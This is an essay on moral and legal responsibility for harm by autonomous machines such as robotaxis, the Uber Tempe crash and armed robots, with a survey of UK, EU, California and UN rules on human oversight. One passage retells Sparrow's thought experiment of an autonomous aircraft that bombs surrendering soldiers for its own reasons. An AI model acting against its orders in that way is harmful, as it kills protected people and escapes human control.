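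When people share a decision, each has less control and knowledge than someone deciding alone. The agent who wrongly answered "No" about the school bus in Austin could not brake the car and knew only what the pictures showed. The engineers decided how the car would treat an answer but knew nothing about this bus. A human driver who passed the bus would have had all the control and knowledge that was divided between the agent and the engineers.

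### Matthias's responsibility gap

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) begins with ordinary machines, which operators can control because the manufacturer's manual describes how they will behave. Someone who burns down their house with a candle is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. Sometimes nobody is responsible, and society bears the loss, as when a technician on Earth steers a Mars vehicle into a hole because of a sandstorm and a 20-minute signal delay.

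Now suppose the vehicle steers itself and learns on Mars which ground is easy to cross. It drives into a hole because the ground resembled terrain it had crossed safely. The operator gave no command. The programmer can argue that the algorithm was suitable and that the vehicle relied on experience it gathered after landing. Machines that learn by trial and error also have to make some mistakes to improve. Matthias concludes that nobody has enough control over a growing class of machine actions to be fairly held responsible for them. He also thinks society cannot realistically give up such machines.

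The argument works best for machines that keep learning after delivery. It applies poorly to the Uber test car in Tempe, because people had chosen its one-second delay and disabled its emergency braking before it set out.

Matthias also dismisses statistics too quickly. He argues that knowing how often a lift performs well does not rule out errors, and so does not help to assign responsibility. But if a company's agents answer 6,000 questions an hour and get 99.9 per cent right, the company can expect about six wrong answers an hour. It does not know which ones will be wrong, but it can decide what a car may do based on a single answer, and it is responsible for that choice.

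### Replies that deny the gap

The most obvious reply, reported in *Find the Gap* (Vallor and Vierkant, 2024), is that whoever deploys a machine they know to be unpredictable is responsible for the harm it does. Those who believe there is a responsibility gap answer that refusing to use such machines would be a mistake once they are safer on average than people. That may justify deploying them, but if the company took every reasonable precaution, the remaining harm looks like an accident for which nobody deserves blame.

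Veluwenkamp and Hindriks argue that the idea of a responsibility gap contradicts itself. They define a gap as a case where blame is fitting but nobody can be blamed. If blame is fitting, there is a reason to blame someone, and there can only be a reason to do something if it is possible. Blame therefore cannot be both fitting and impossible.

This argument depends heavily on the definition. A victim's family could accept it and still object that a death that would have sent a human driver to prison sends nobody there if a machine was driving. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks reply that the comparison is unfair, because a machine without moral agency is more like a young child than an adult. The analogy is limited, since people do hold parents responsible for leaving a child unsupervised near a road.

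Veluwenkamp and Hindriks describe how blame can be indirect. A drunk driver may be unable to react in time but is to blame for having got into the car. The blame can also pass to someone else. If safety managers at a factory fail to install a guard and a machine injures a worker, the staff running the machine may have an excuse, and the blame then falls on the managers. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks call such people "enablers", a group that includes designers, manufacturers and regulators. In an earlier paper, *The risks of autonomous machines* (2023), Hindriks and Veluwenkamp conclude that harm done by autonomous machines is either blameless or indirectly the fault of enablers.

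They think the real problem is a "control gap", where a machine has too little control over its behaviour to keep the risk to others acceptable. The acceptable risk may be lower for a machine than for a person. People may excuse a careful driver dazzled by the sun, but they need not excuse a company for selling a car whose cameras fail in sunlight.

Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that there are too many responsible people, not too few. His argument concerns answerability (the duty to explain oneself) rather than blame. He uses Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through bad luck. The driver did nothing wrong, but it would be callous to tell the parents that the death had nothing to do with him. Kiener holds that people must answer for a harm if they caused it and had a duty to guard against it, even if they took every precaution. With a driverless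 lorry, the programmers, testers and interface designers may all meet both conditions.

A duty to explain gives victims someone to ask, which a fine paid by a company does not. It does not determine who should pay compensation or face punishment. When dozens of people each owe an explanation, each can easily leave it to the others.

Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, also denies the gap. Vallor and Vierkant describe him as arguing that people already hold each other to account for unpredictable agents, such as dogs that bite. They agree that incomplete knowledge and control are common. Hunger, tiredness and unnoticed bias affect human decisions, but people still hold each other responsible, partly because doing so teaches them to act better.

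For Vallor and Vierkant, the problem is instead that software, unlike people, is not vulnerable to blame and so is not changed by it. The people behind the software are often too far from the victims to hear their complaints. A remote agent who answers within seconds and moves on to the next car may never learn what happened. A company could reduce this distance by telling agents the outcomes of their answers, including harmless mistakes.

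Danaher argues in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* that some responsibility gaps are welcome. Leaving certain painful choices to a machine may be a relief, but this is little comfort to someone injured by a foreseeable fault.

### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how blame can fall on the wrong person. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human absorbs the blame for a failure they had limited control over, which protects the technology's reputation.

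Elish's main examples are the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. At Three Mile Island, operators shut off emergency pumps because they thought there was too much water in the system. The control room had no direct gauge of the cooling water, and an indirect reading misled them. Newspapers reported the accident as human error.

On Flight 447, ice blocked the airspeed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. One of the pilots pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled. The angle then became so extreme that the computer treated the reading as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot rightly lowered the nose, the warning started again. The manufacturer had begun to replace the sensors on this model but had not yet replaced those on this aircraft.

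Elish also blames the way regulators certify autopilots. They consider an autopilot to be working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the handover then goes wrong, no component has failed by that standard, so only the pilot is left to blame.

These are a few famous accidents, so they do not show how often operators absorb blame unfairly. Elish's counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The press blamed the computer. The technicians could not have known anything was wrong, and investigators had identified the manufacturer's fault before the story became public. Elish also does not claim that operators in crumple zones are innocent. The Three Mile Island operators made the accident worse, but other people had created the conditions in which they made their mistakes.

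### The Tempe prosecution

Elish wrote about the Tempe crash before anyone knew whether the safety operator would face charges. Within days of the crash, the city's police chief told a reporter that Uber would probably not be at fault, but did not rule out charges against the operator.

Uber settled with members of Elaine Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash. In March 2019 the county attorney who reviewed the case found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. A grand jury indicted the operator for negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

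The NTSB gave the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors.

The operator was partly to blame, not merely a scapegoat. Watching the road was her job, she knew that, and she could have looked up and braked. But Uber's choices limited her control. It had removed the second person from the car, and the software alerted her only 0.2 seconds before impact. Because people are poor at watching for rare hazards, Uber could have foreseen that its operator would sometimes be inattentive, even if it could not have foreseen when.

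There was no responsibility gap in Tempe, because both the operator and people at Uber had enough control and knowledge to bear some blame. Yet one employee got a criminal record while the company did not, roughly as Elish's theory would predict.

The decision not to charge Uber does not mean that the company was blameless. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) point out in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* that criminal responsibility usually has stricter conditions of knowledge, intention and opportunity than liability for damages. It is relatively easy to prove that one person looked away from the road, but much harder to prove a crime when the fault consists of many decisions about staffing, testing and software by different people. Prosecutors who follow the evidence may therefore charge only the operator, even if they have no wish to protect the company.

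### Meaningful human control

Campaigners and diplomats began to demand "meaningful human control" in debates about weapons that select their own targets. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* explains that a person who is present may still be unable to control a system that acts faster than they can think. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turned the phrase into two conditions that designers could work towards.

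The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the facts that bear on those reasons, even if the situation changes. An example of failure is software that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but had learned to look for snow, because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background. It gave the right answers, but would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. In Austin, the reason for stopping was the children's safety, and the relevant fact was that the bus's stop arms were out. When the car drove on, it was responding to the agent's answer and no longer to that fact.

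The tracing condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand both what it can do and that others may justifiably hold them responsible for its effects. Suppose that programmers know a robot's weaknesses but think its commanders are responsible for how they use it. The commanders accept this responsibility but overestimate the robot. Nobody meets both requirements, so Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that there is a responsibility gap. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks would look for people who are indirectly to blame, such as those who failed to train the commanders.

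Under the tracing condition, operators also have a duty before anything goes wrong. Pilots, for example, have to check that their aircraft will let them take any action they may need to. They cannot inspect everything themselves, so they rely on engineers and mechanics, who take on part of the responsibility. Designers must make such checks possible. A company that hides a robot's weaknesses from its operators therefore has a weaker case for blaming them later.

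The conditions are easier to apply to one decision than to a whole robot. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* treats tracking as a matter of degree, and there is no agreed level that counts as sufficient. People can also disagree about whose reasons count, since a passenger may want the car to hurry when the law requires it to wait for the bus. Nor does control make a system good, because a commander who knowingly uses a crude robot for an unlawful attack can satisfy both conditions.

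Engineers can sometimes meet the conditions without improving the robot. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest giving a vehicle a separate lane if it cannot deal safely with cyclists. They also recommend finding out whether people are able and motivated to do the tasks designers leave to them. To follow this recommendation, Uber would have had to find this out about its lone safety operator.

### The moral buffer

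An operator can meet the conditions for responsibility and still not feel responsible. CERNA calls the tendency to disengage morally from a robot's actions a "moral buffer", and Grinbaum and colleagues list it separately from trust bias. An operator with a trust bias believes the robot is right, while one with a moral buffer may have doubts but still think of the decision as the robot's. For example, an operator who answers hundreds of short questions about cones and lanes could come to treat the work as data entry.

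Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite concerns that relying on computers reduces people's sense of responsibility. They argue that a strict legal duty will not help if commanders do not experience a robot's actions as their own, and they recommend training and experience. But a company that reminds its operators that they are responsible without giving them more time, information or power to refuse would be building a moral crumple zone.

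### Armed robots

Armed robots make these problems more serious because a mistake can kill people whom the laws of war protect. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* retells a thought experiment by the philosopher Robert Sparrow, in which an autonomous aircraft bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft chooses to do this for reasons of its own, not because of a targeting error, and Sparrow asks who could be guilty of the crime.

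In *Ethics and Authority Sharing for Autonomous Armed Robots*, Gros, Tessier and Pichevin consider a robot and an operator who can take authority from each other. They treat the robot as a tool when the operator has authority, and hold the operator responsible for any accident it causes. For when the robot has authority, they propose a kind of contract based on the laws of war and the rules of engagement. A party that breaks the contract loses authority. If the other party sees that the contract is about to be broken, for instance because a civilian is being aimed at, and does nothing, it is equally responsible.

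A duty to intervene makes sense for an operator who has the time and information to act. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* notes that operators of automated weapons often lack both. The crew that shot down the British Tornado in 2003 had little time or information. If they had formal authority throughout, the rule for tools would make them responsible for the deaths, even though other people had set the overly broad criteria and trained the crew badly.

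The rule for robots is even weaker. Gros and colleagues suggest that if a robot is responsible for an unlawful act, engineers should replace the faulty part or program. This may prevent another such act, but the engineers and commanders who gave the robot authority would still owe the victims an explanation.

Lawyers also disagree about how close to an attack a human decision has to be. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss Asaro's view that a person must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Roorda thinks a commander can keep enough control by following proper targeting procedures before sending the weapon out. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that control can work at a distance, but doubt that current procedures are enough. The commander would have to judge how accurate the weapon is, whether it can operate within the law in that place, how well it resists hacking and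 whether anyone could switch it off in time, and may not be able to judge all this even when ordered to.

### How laws divide the duties

Lawmakers can assign duties before an accident, so that courts need not reconstruct them afterwards. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 does the most to protect a person in the car. Its "user-in-charge", someone in the vehicle who could take control but is not driving, is immune from prosecution for the way the car drives itself. The immunity ends if the car asks them to take over and the time allowed runs out. Journeys without such a person need a licensed operator, which here means a company rather than someone at a screen. In 2025 the government planned to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027, with pilot services from spring 2026.

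Article 14 of the EU's AI Act sets out human oversight duties for high-risk systems. These duties were originally due to start in August 2026 for most such systems and in August 2027 for those built into regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. The Act does not cover military systems. It also leaves most requirements for road vehicles to separate vehicle-approval law, so it would not directly govern a robotaxi's remote agents.

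The EU's Machinery Regulation covers many other robots and applies from 20 January 2027. The new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and lets injured people claim compensation without proving that the manufacturer was careless, but they must still show that the product was defective.

From July 2026, a California law passed in 2024 allows police to issue a notice to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule, because there is no driver to ticket. In 2025, the state's DMV proposed qualifications and training for remote drivers and remote assistants. United Nations Regulation 157 covers cars that keep their lane by themselves but have a driver on board who can take over. A broader UN draft on automated driving, from January 2026, would require manufacturers to show how they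 manage safety and to report problems that occur in use.

| Rule | Who must do what | Is the operator protected? | Records and disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Automated Vehicles Act | The company behind the system answers for how it drives; a licensed company handles problems on journeys with nobody in charge | Yes, in the car; the immunity does not extend to remote staff | Companies must share safety information; hiding or falsifying it can be a crime |
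| EU AI Act, Article 14 and related duties | Providers must let overseers understand, override and stop the system; organisations that use it must choose competent, trained overseers | Indirectly, through better tools and training; no immunity | Automatic logs, which users of the system must keep for at least six months |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Manufacturers of autonomous mobile machines must let a supervisor monitor and stop them from a distance | Indirectly, through safer design; no immunity | Data on safety-related software decisions, kept for a year |
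| EU Product Liability Directive | Manufacturers must compensate people harmed by defective products | Partly: victims can claim from the manufacturer instead | Courts can order disclosure, and may presume a defect if the company refuses |
| California's 2024 law | Manufacturers receive notices when their driverless cars break traffic rules | Partly: the notice goes to the company | Manufacturers must report the notices to the DMV |
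| UN Regulation 157 | Manufacturers must build cars that request a takeover and can stop if nobody responds | No; national law decides | When the system was on, when it requested a takeover and when the driver took over |

These rules mostly place duties on companies, which control the design, the staffing and the records. Only the British Act gives immunity to an individual, and it covers only someone inside the car.

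### A wrong answer from a remote agent

Suppose a robotaxi stops for a school bus, a remote agent wrongly answers "No" to its question, and the car drives on and injures a child. The laws in the table show how differently the law could treat this mistake, although none of them governed the real case in Austin, where nobody was hurt.

Under the British scheme, regulators would look first at the companies behind the car and the service. They could ask why one answer outweighed the car's own evidence, and whether the agent had enough time and training. The agent would not have the immunity that a user-in-charge has, so the agent's liability might depend on whether answering a question could count as driving.

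In California, the police could send the company a notice for passing the bus, and the agent would not get a traffic ticket. But the notice would not show whether the software or the agent had made the mistake, so the DMV would have to ask for a record of their exchange.

In the EU, the child's family could claim against the manufacturer under the new directive if the car was defective. They might argue that a safe car would not drive past extended stop arms because of one mistaken answer. The agent's mistake would not reduce what the manufacturer owed the child. If the manufacturer refused a court's order to hand over the relevant records, the court could presume the car was defective.

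Article 14 would not apply directly, but the principles behind it would also be relevant. An overseer must be able to interpret what the system shows, and a double question like the one in Austin makes this needlessly hard.

A recorder that met only the requirements of Regulation 157 would be of little use here. It would show that the automated system was driving throughout and that nobody took over, but not the exchange with the agent. An investigator therefore could not tell whether the agent was careless or the company had given the agent a misleading picture.

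Under vicarious liability, the agent's employer would normally have to pay for harm caused by the agent's mistake at work. This gives the agent more protection from paying damages than from prosecution. If the agent had been watching a video instead of the bus, a prosecutor could consider charges under ordinary criminal law, as in Tempe. An agent who had looked carefully at a poor picture and had only a few seconds to answer would have a much stronger excuse.
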